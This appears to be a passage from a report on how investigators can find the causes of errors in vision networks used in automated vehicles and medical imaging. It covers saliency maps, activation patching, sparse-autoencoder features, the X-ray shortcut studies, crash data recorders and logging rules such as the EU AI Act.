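When manufacturers collect more examples of a failure and retrain, they nearly run the test for missing data. But a new release usually contains other changes too, as Uber's and Waymo's did. To find out whether the new examples fixed the failure, the manufacturer could train a second set of networks in the same way as the release but without those examples. This would roughly double the cost of training, and the manufacturer would be paying for it when it already had a network that worked.

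## Looking inside the network for the cause

Retraining produces a new network, but an investigator may want to know what happened inside the one that failed. A network turns an image into an answer by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with a working copy of the network can read or overwrite them. Interpretability methods use activations, or the features of the input, to explain an output.

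Some of these methods only describe the network, marking the pixels or activations that go along with an output. Others change an activation and measure what happens to the output. Only the second kind can meet the but-for test. Descriptive methods are quicker, though, and their pictures can look very convincing.

### How a gradient becomes a heat map

A saliency map colours an image to show which parts mattered to a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the list of pixel values and S is the score for one class. For each pixel, this is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The map shows the pixels with the fastest change in the strongest colours.

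Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, starts from the network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It uses the gradient to weight each grid by its effect on the score, adds the weighted grids, enlarges the result and lays it over the image.

A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, while an investigator usually cares about large ones. Suppose a toy network's pneumonia score equals the brightness of a hospital's marker on the X-ray, capped at 1, and the marker's brightness is 2. Dimming the marker slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero and the saliency map is blank. Removing the marker lowers the score to 0, so the marker passes the but-for test even though the map doesn't show it.

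Another method, Integrated Gradients, reduces this problem. For each pixel, it averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and blank values. In the toy case the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the marker gets credit for the whole score. The result depends on which image the analyst chooses as the blank, and the right choice is not obvious for an X-ray.

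### Testing the heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew its saliency maps each time. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training.

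Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result: after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the signed ranking of the pixels no longer matched the original, but a viewer could still make out the bird. In a second test, which used networks trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backprop still marked plausible parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, showed that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backprop also passed when tested on purpose-built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect a method but doesn't prove that it is useless.

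A later experiment more closely resembled the problem an investigator faces. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training images, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. One network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and every X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to other images and checked that more than 85% of them switched to the class associated with it. For a clean network, no more than 10% could switch.

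They then compared each heat map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and two unrelated images normally score close to 0.

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (an average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

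The maps highlighted the hospital tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it fairly strongly when the network did not, so an investigator could easily blame the tag by mistake. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a flawed classifier, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been told about possible false cues. Only those who had been told and who also used TCAV, a method that measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance, clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scored explanations differently and argued that some may detect cues nobody has specified. Still, heat maps seem much more useful for checking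 a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version October 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each abnormality, and a separate group drew outlines for comparison. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and 76.2% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. It beat the radiologists on two conditions, including consolidation, where its overlap was 56.1% better.

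As Saporta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell whether a poor match is due to the map or the network. If a network identifies lung lesions by something other than the lesion, an accurate map should miss the lesion. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures whether the network relies on the same regions as doctors, not whether the map accurately shows what the network relies on. The main comparison also used only images in which the network had correctly found the condition, whereas an investigator starts with an error the network has made.

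Newer results are more favourable but share some of these limits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images overlapped with radiologists' outlines by an average of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, all from images it had classified correctly. They judged that 93% of the maps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and that 9% showed attention to visible artefacts.

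*Hide and Seek* (2026) used a better standard, the known behaviour of the network. The study trained classifiers with a shortcut at 11 strengths, from 0% to 100%, and checked whether its method gave less credit to real concepts as the classifiers relied more on the shortcut. The correlation was 0.85 on one collection of photographs and 0.82 on another. These results are good evidence about averages over many images, but weaker evidence that the method can explain a particular error.

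### Copying one internal value across

Activation patching is the most direct way to apply the but-for test inside a network. The analyst needs two images that differ in one respect, one that the network gets wrong and one that it gets right. In the invented dusk case, these are the original image, where the pedestrian scores 0.34, and the version edited to remove the glare, where the pedestrian scores 0.62.

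1. Run the network on the image without glare and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the original image and confirm the score of 0.34.
3. Run it on the original again, but at one layer and one position, overwrite the activation with the stored one. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Calculate the share of the gap that the copied value recovers. If the score rises to 0.55, the share is (0.55 − 0.34) / (0.62 − 0.34) = 0.75. The score is also above the threshold of 0.50, so the miss disappears.
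5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

*Where To Look?* (2026) uses this share to trace image encoders, with noise in place of glare. Each position in each layer needs its own run, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes as the method's main drawback. A network with 12 layers and 50 positions would need 600 runs on a single image, which is a modest amount of computation for one incident.

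The edited image showed that the glare mattered, and patching shows where in the network it disrupted the detection. If only values from the early layers restore the detection, the glare probably kept the network from detecting the person's outline. If the outline survives until late in the network and some other signal then outweighs it, the remedy may be different. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) draws this distinction for models that combine images with text. A model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a blue banana may have encoded the blue but answered from general knowledge about bananas. Copying activations from the text positions changed at most 2% of answers, while copying those from the image positions accounted for most of the effect.

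In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied the method to a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list, the summary token, from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then moved activations between the two runs. Separately, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the count from the same activations.

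| Activations | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape patches, last layers | More than 90% accurate | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% accurate | No |

Copying the summary token changed the answer only in the last layers. Being able to read "pedestrian" somewhere in a car's network therefore does not show that the network used that information there. The counting network was 100% accurate on its test images, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not diagnose a real error.

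Patching can point to a false cause or miss a real one. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that rely on a false cue, such as a water background behind a bird. They replaced the activations at the cue's location, and only there, with those from a matching image without the cue. In early layers this undid most of the cue's effect, but in later layers it did little because the effect had spread to the rest of the network. For 86% to 93% of the image pairs, the patch permanently stopped working at some depth, typically about 60% of the way through. An analyst who patched only late layers would have wrongly ruled out the cue as a cause.

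The opposite mistake is to copy in the answer. Suppose a network calls a jay a heron, and the analyst patches in late activations from another jay that it recognised. The output may change to "jay" just because those activations already contained the answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) controls for this by taking the activations from an image with a different correct answer, such as a sparrow, and counting a success only if the output becomes "jay".

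### Features that people can name

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that activation 412 in layer 9 matters is little help. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these responses. It approximates a layer's activations z as a sum, z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given image. Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

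A recent medical example comes from the company Goodfire. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. There are four combinations of patients with or without a collapsed lung and with or without a drain, and the classifier's accuracy on the worst of them was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%.

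The researchers split the network's activations into 12,288 features, of which 64 were active at a time. They kept the 120 that best separated the two groups and had a language model score each on whether it marked something other than the disease. Several of the top-scoring features followed the line of a drain across the chest. Others marked heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. When the researchers retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on directions derived from these features, several versions matched or exceeded 56.0%.

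This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed what the classifier relied on and its errors fell. It is less clear that they isolated the drain, because the best versions penalised several directions together, and some of these may have represented other cues. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the result by four percentage points. The search was also easier because the instructions to the language model mentioned medical equipment and the drain shortcut was already well known.

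Most diagnoses of single mistakes are still preliminary. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) traces how a network misclassified a tiger cat as a boxer dog. One chain of concepts led from the lower half of the picture to "tiger cat", while another led from the upper half to "boxer" and determined the network's answer. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) examines a network that mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Its method produced the phrase "wetland habitat", which is a plausible explanation because most of the herons in the training data stood in wetlands. Confirming it would require showing the network the same jay against a woodland background to see whether the answer changed.

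Features are also easy to misname. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports that the part of an image where a feature is active is often not what activates it. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth needed the eyes and nose as well.

A correctly named feature may still have little effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the image regions its features marked weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Yet suppressing the features never changed the final answer. The features marked parts of the image that mattered, but they did not cause the result. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) measured each candidate feature's effect on each type of error in a model that writes reports on medical images,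 and most had almost none. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) instead looks for the connections behind a behaviour. It identified those behind the errors that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, makes when a picture contains misleading writing.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The history of X-ray shortcuts shows how much of a network's failure can be diagnosed without looking inside it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random patient with pneumonia scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

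| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| A third system, in Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined result is suspiciously higher than the result for either hospital system alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ranked patients only by hospital system would have scored 0.861. A network could have learned to do this. When the researchers trained one to identify the hospital system, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. They also mapped the image regions that helped the network identify the system. One influential feature was the laterality label, a letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

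They then tested the suspicion by changing the training data. When both hospital systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on patients from the hospitals it was trained on. When they made the rate about ten times higher at one of the two, the network did better on patients from those hospitals but not in Indiana. Only the rates differed, so this is good evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue, and they found it without examining the network's activations.

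*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes an extreme case. Developers had trained detectors on COVID-19 images from publications and websites and on images of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector and tested it on X-rays from Spain, where it lost half its predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling was unlikely to be the cause.

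The researchers' heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted laterality markers, and also arrows and the edges of the image. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and the change was significantly larger than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size, a control that makes the result convincing.

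The outside data mattered as much as the heat maps. An ordinary test set would have hidden the fault because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, it often contains the same false correlation as the training data. The Spanish X-rays revealed that something was seriously wrong, but not that the marker was involved. The heat maps suggested the marker, but such maps produce false positives so often that they could not show it did any harm.

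Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed in the same way in both collections, so a network could rely on position and still do well on the Spanish images. Exchanging markers also provides evidence only about the detector in general. To explain one patient's wrong result, an investigator would have to replace the marker on that patient's X-ray.

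### Does prevention need an internal explanation?

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before a medical network goes into use. Looking inside the network helps because developers can't tell from an error rate whether a mistake is a one-off or follows from a general rule. If a network missed a collapsed lung because it relies on seeing a chest drain, it will miss others in patients whom doctors have not yet treated. A miss caused by a quirk in a few pixels doesn't put the next patient at greater risk. Outside tests can distinguish the two causes only if somebody thinks to vary whether the drain is present.

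Sceptics reply that the tests that settled the X-ray cases changed the training data or the image, without looking inside the network. A manufacturer that finds high error rates among untreated patients can collect more of their X-rays without knowing which activations were involved. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites critics who say few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance.

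There is also evidence that internal explanations can fail to account for a model's errors, which are what an investigator needs to explain. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined "circuits", small parts of a language model that researchers believe carry out a task. They replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and compared its answers with the full model's. On a task of choosing between two names, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On most of the prompts the model got wrong, then, the circuit gave the correct answer. Adding some omitted components to one circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, so the errors had a traceable mechanism that the accepted circuit had left out. Vision networks may differ from language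 models, but circuits that researchers find from correct answers could easily omit the causes of errors there too.

The sceptics seem right about most prevention, but looking inside the network is worth the trouble when nobody knows what the failed case has in common with others, because engineers can use a feature to search for similar cases. Suppose an engineer finds that a "drain" feature was inactive in the missed X-ray. To test whether this explains the miss, the engineer can count the network's errors on 400 stored X-rays of collapsed lungs with the feature active and 400 without. If the network misses 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, it has probably learned a general rule. If it misses 6% of each, the drain is a poor explanation.

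### What to demand of an internal explanation

Before accepting an internal explanation from a manufacturer or an expert witness, an investigator could reasonably ask for the following.

1. The proposed mechanism reproduces the actual error. A mechanism that would have detected the pedestrian cannot explain why the car's network missed her.
2. Someone changed the mechanism in the version of the network that failed, on the recorded image, and the error went away. They tried early layers as well as late ones, and ruled out the possibility that they had copied in the answer.
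3. Changes of the same size elsewhere did much less. If suppressing 20 random features also restores the detection, the chosen one is nothing special.
4. The same change in the outside world has the same effect. If the explanation is that the network relied on a hospital marker, covering the marker on the original X-ray should alter the result.
5. The analyst predicted the results on new images before running them, including some on which the network should succeed.
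6. The method has found faults that other people planted in similar networks, and has not reported them in networks that were clean.
7. The report lists every layer, feature and image pair that the analyst tried. With 12,288 features to choose from, a search will nearly always turn up one with a persuasive name.

Few published explanations of vision errors would meet all seven. A heat map alone meets none of them, though it may be a sensible way to choose what to test first.

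## What must be recorded for a cause to be found

An investigator can patch an activation or replay a crash only if someone has saved the network and its input, though the methods differ in what else they need.

| Method | Records it needs | Who normally has them |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse-event reports | Software version, threshold, the misread image, the make of scanner, and how often people use the device | Manufacturer and hospital |
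| Forensic investigation | A copy of the release that still runs, its change history, logs, messages to and from remote helpers, and a list of everyone who handled the evidence | Manufacturer |
| Replay | Raw sensor data, weights, thresholds and other settings, maps, sensor calibration, the timing of messages between modules, and each module's output | Vehicle and manufacturer |
| Data attribution | Training data with labels, data lineage, training code, random seeds, the order of the examples, and copies of the network saved during training (checkpoints) | Manufacturer and its data suppliers |
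| Interpretability | Weights, the exact input, the code that prepares it, and a comparison image that the network gets right | Manufacturer |

Data lineage records where training data came from and how people changed it. A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and reusing it makes the program repeat them. MAGIC, for example, needs the seed to recreate the network's starting weights.

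Some of these records can be recomputed from others. Anyone with the weights and the exact image can recompute every activation, so there is no need to store them all. The scores and tracks from the day are still worth logging, because they show whether a rerun reproduces the original run. If the car logged a score of 0.34 for a pedestrian and the rerun gives 0.41, something is missing from the archive, perhaps the camera's calibration. The recording also has to start early enough for the tracker to build up the same tracks. A network that carries memory from one frame to the next may need a longer recording or a saved copy of that memory.

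A remote helper's messages must be recorded because nobody can recompute them. In the school bus case of January 2026, even a perfect sensor recording without the helper's "No" would show a robotaxi stopping for a bus and then driving past it for no visible reason. Investigators also need the video the helper saw, which may have been blurrier than the car's own or a second or two behind it.

### How much data a crash produces

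Suppose a car has eight colour cameras, each producing 30 frames a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed frame takes about 6.2 megabytes. The eight cameras together produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second, or 45 gigabytes in 30 seconds, not counting lidar and radar. If 3,000 such cars each drove ten hours a day, they would produce roughly 160 million gigabytes daily, so no company could sensibly keep everything.

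Thirty seconds of this data, about 45 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary memory card. But no one can tell in advance which 30 seconds will matter, so the car has to record all the time and overwrite the oldest data. At 1.5 gigabytes a second, a solid-state drive rated for 600 terabytes of writing, a common figure for a one-terabyte consumer model, would reach its rating after about 110 hours of driving. The alternative is to hold the data in working memory and copy it to permanent storage after a crash. At one gigabyte a second the copying would take 45 seconds, and any data not yet copied would be lost if the crash cut the power.

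More compact formats help. A typical colour sensor measures only one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two. Storing the sensor's own values at 12 bits each cuts the 45 gigabytes to about 22 and loses nothing, provided the archive includes the software that fills in the colours. Ordinary video compression at 10 megabits a second per camera reduces the same 30 seconds to 300 megabytes, but it discards fine detail, which can change a network's scores.

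Engineers can measure how much compression shifts the scores by running the network on compressed and uncompressed copies of other scenes. If the shift never exceeds 0.02, a pedestrian who scored 0.34 against a threshold of 0.50 would have been missed with or without compression. With a threshold of 0.35, the network might have detected the pedestrian in one version of the image and missed them in the other.

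The network itself is small by comparison. One with 100 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 200 megabytes, so a year of weekly releases would need about 10 gigabytes. Storing that much costs too little to excuse a company that cannot produce the version that was in the car.

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar signals around a crash. Ten signals of two bytes each, sampled ten times a second for 20 seconds, take up 4,000 bytes. The uncompressed camera recording is about 11 million times larger.

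### What vehicle rules make manufacturers keep

The American rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, specifies what a recorder must store but does not require vehicles to have one, though nearly all new vehicles do. The original 2006 rule required five seconds of data before a crash, sampled twice a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, after the agency's research found that five seconds often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road. After manufacturers asked for more time, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) required a quarter of a large manufacturer's new vehicles to comply from September 2028, rising to all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032.

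The longer recording will give a much better account of what the driver and the car did, but it will not explain a perception failure, because speed, throttle and brake signals don't show what the network detected. The recorder may not save anything after a pedestrian crash. It saves data when an airbag or similar restraint fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 70 kg person at 64 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h.

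UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver is allowed to look away. In addition to an event data recorder, it requires a "data storage system for automated driving", which logs when the system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Each entry has a date, a time and an identifier for the software. In comments that NHTSA summarises, an IEEE vehicle-technology group called this kind of recorder a "Scientific Witness" because it distinguishes human from machine driving.

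Such a log can show who was driving, and the identifier helps investigators ask for the right software. But a manufacturer has to change the regulation's identifier only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so two slightly different networks might share one. The regulation leaves access to the log to national law. The UN's newer rules for automated driving in general, which its vehicle forum scheduled for adoption in June 2026, place more emphasis on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service. They still rely on the manufacturer to explain a failure.

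China's GB 44497, a mandatory standard that took effect in January 2026, comes closer to what an investigator needs. The recorder must store information about the surroundings as well as the car's motion, the system's state and the driver's actions. A record of detected objects can show that the system missed a pedestrian, but an investigator still needs the image and the model's weights to find out why.

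California has the most ambitious rule on sensor data. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify, before deploying automated vehicles, that the vehicles store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and kept for three years.

However, the article defines the recorder as a device that stores technical information about the "status and operation" of the sensors. A manufacturer could argue that a log showing that the camera was working satisfies this definition, but an investigator would want the camera's images. The clause also covers only the time before a collision. A recorder that stopped at impact would have missed the dragging in the Cruise case, and the clause would not apply when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

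| Rule | Main contents | Period | Could an outsider rerun the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Speed, throttle and brake signals | 5 seconds before a crash, becoming 20 seconds between 2028 and 2031 | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times of handovers, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with a software identifier | Continuing log, with access left to national law | No |
| China GB 44497 | Events, motion, system state, surroundings and driver's actions | Events, and data from around a crash | No, without the original images and the weights |
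| California Article 3.8 | Sensor data | At least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | Only if the data include images and the manufacturer supplies the network |

California's regulator, the DMV, can ask for more. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced wider reporting of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Police may now send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV can also demand information about violations and other risky behaviour. These powers cover cases like the school buses, but a manufacturer's written answer is much weaker evidence than a recording that others can replay.

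The same rules cause old software to be replaced sooner, because the owner of a private automated vehicle may not use its automated mode on public roads until the car has the latest validated safety and map updates.

### Two Ford crashes with little to examine

In February 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driver-assistance system, hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Ford using the system hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. According to NTSB (2026), the recorded data showed no braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before either impact.

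The board concluded that both Ford drivers had relied too heavily on BlueCruise. It also criticised the driver-monitoring cameras, which could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. These findings explain why neither driver intervened, but not why BlueCruise did not brake.

If a record shows only that a vehicle did not brake, the error could have been in the network, in the software that filters its detections, or in the planner. Investigators can tell which only from records made inside the system. Driver-assistance systems, for instance, often discount radar echoes from stationary objects so that they don't brake for signs and bridges.

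The NTSB found that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data in a crash. Manufacturers therefore often lack the information they need to report crashes under NHTSA's standing order, and some never learn that a crash happened. The board recommended requiring crash recording and automatic notification. A reporting order without a recording rule also gives companies an incentive to collect less data, because they will then have fewer crashes to report.

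### The recording in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 the driver of a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone while the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had saved a "collision snapshot" with video and signals from its computers. The plaintiffs' forensic expert told the court that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. For years Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' experts eventually recovered evidence of the upload from a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then located the snapshot. The company said it had made an honest mistake and had not hidden anything.

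In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The company had said it would appeal.

The ruling doesn't establish a technical cause for the perception system's part in the crash. Jurors had to consider the software along with the driver's conduct, Tesla's warnings and its marketing of Autopilot. The dispute does show that a good recorder helps little if only one side can read the data. This car had stored far more than Part 563 requires, but Tesla came to hold the only usable copy, and the other side needed years and a forensic reconstruction to establish that the copy existed.

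An event data recorder is better in this one respect because Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. Police and opposing experts therefore don't have to ask the company what is on it.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has general logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but they mostly leave out cars. The Act sorts regulated products into two lists. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of this year's amendments, under which only a few articles apply to AI in products on the second list, which includes motor vehicles. The logging articles are not among them. Medical devices are on the first list, so a mammography system that needs outside assessment before sale would normally come under the logging rules.

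Three articles deal with logs.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
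- Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for the deployer, such as a hospital, for logs under its control.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features to store the input that led to a match, but it does not list what a medical device must log. Someone investigating a false match can therefore count on a record of the input, which someone investigating a missed tumour might not have.

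Six months is also far too short for cancer screening. The London mammography study counted cancers detected up to 39 months after the scan. By then the hospital would probably still have the X-ray, but the score, threshold and software version could be gone. A provider could hardly argue that six months suits the purpose of such a system, but the explicit six-month minimum is still the easiest number to build into a product.

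Article 18 requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years. This documentation describes the training data, including their origin, selection and labelling. An investigator may suspect from the description that elderly patients were missing, but would need the data themselves to retrain the network.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the new dates:

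| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one of the reasons. Further changes may come before 2028. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products. The Future of Life Institute's text shows that this power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. The manufacturer's logging duties for a medical device could therefore be reduced while the hospital's remain.

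Standards writers are still working out what a good log contains. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft. A European companion written for the AI Act was further behind. Its public consultation began on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*.

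A common format would let outsiders read logs from different manufacturers with the same tools. It won't help much if the manufacturer didn't foresee the failure in its risk analysis, because the log may then lack the relevant signal.

### Telling the authorities before altering the system

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. As with American device reports, the duty to report therefore arises before anyone has tested the cause.

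The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is probably the most valuable part of the article for an investigator of learned systems, but it is weaker than it first appears.

The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission or keep a copy of the system. It also covers only investigations that alter the system, whereas most evidence disappears through ordinary updates. If a hospital's scan software misses a tumour and the manufacturer retrains the network to prevent another miss, the manufacturer could call this a correction rather than an investigation. Authorities could preserve the evidence without delaying the safety update by asking for a running copy of the old version as soon as they receive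 the notice.

Medical device manufacturers use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries and deaths under the EU's device regulation, which has a very similar ban on altering the evidence already in force. The AI Act's ban may not be covered by the Act's new timetable, because Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes that timetable as postponing only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, few if any providers are likely to have anything to report under Article 73.

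### Tracing a medical error back through the data

The most detailed official advice on keeping training records for medical AI is still a draft. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published it in April 2026 as *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The forum asks manufacturers to document where data came from and how it was moved and transformed, so that errors found after sale can be traced "back to potential root causes".

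In the pneumonia example, good lineage could show that the manufacturer had collected X-rays of elderly patients but lost them during data cleaning, perhaps because a program rejected scans that showed a pacemaker. That problem would need a different remedy than if the manufacturer had never collected them. The draft also recommends marking synthetic images at creation. If a network had learned about a rare disease mostly from synthetic scans, an investigator could then discover this and test whether it contributed to the failure.

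For systems in use, IMDRF recommends having a way to tell whether a fault came from the model or the surrounding software, and being able to return to an earlier version. Logs could include the input, the output, the model version, the time, what the user did, and any heat map the device displayed. These records would be nearly enough to rerun a missed diagnosis if the manufacturer also kept the network.

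Version control matters even more when devices differ between hospitals. The draft describes "customization", in which a hospital uses settings from a range the manufacturer has already validated, and "localization", in which someone retrains the model on local data. After localization, two hospitals with the same product may be running different networks. An investigator who tests the manufacturer's standard copy could then wrongly conclude that the hospital's network would have found the tumour.

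The draft says data should remain available for investigating adverse events and malfunctions, but it sets no number of years, leaving the period to be decided by weighing legal requirements, clinical value and privacy. It also states that it is neither regulation nor guidance. A manufacturer that deleted its training images next year would not violate the draft, but it could no longer retrain its model with the suspect examples removed.

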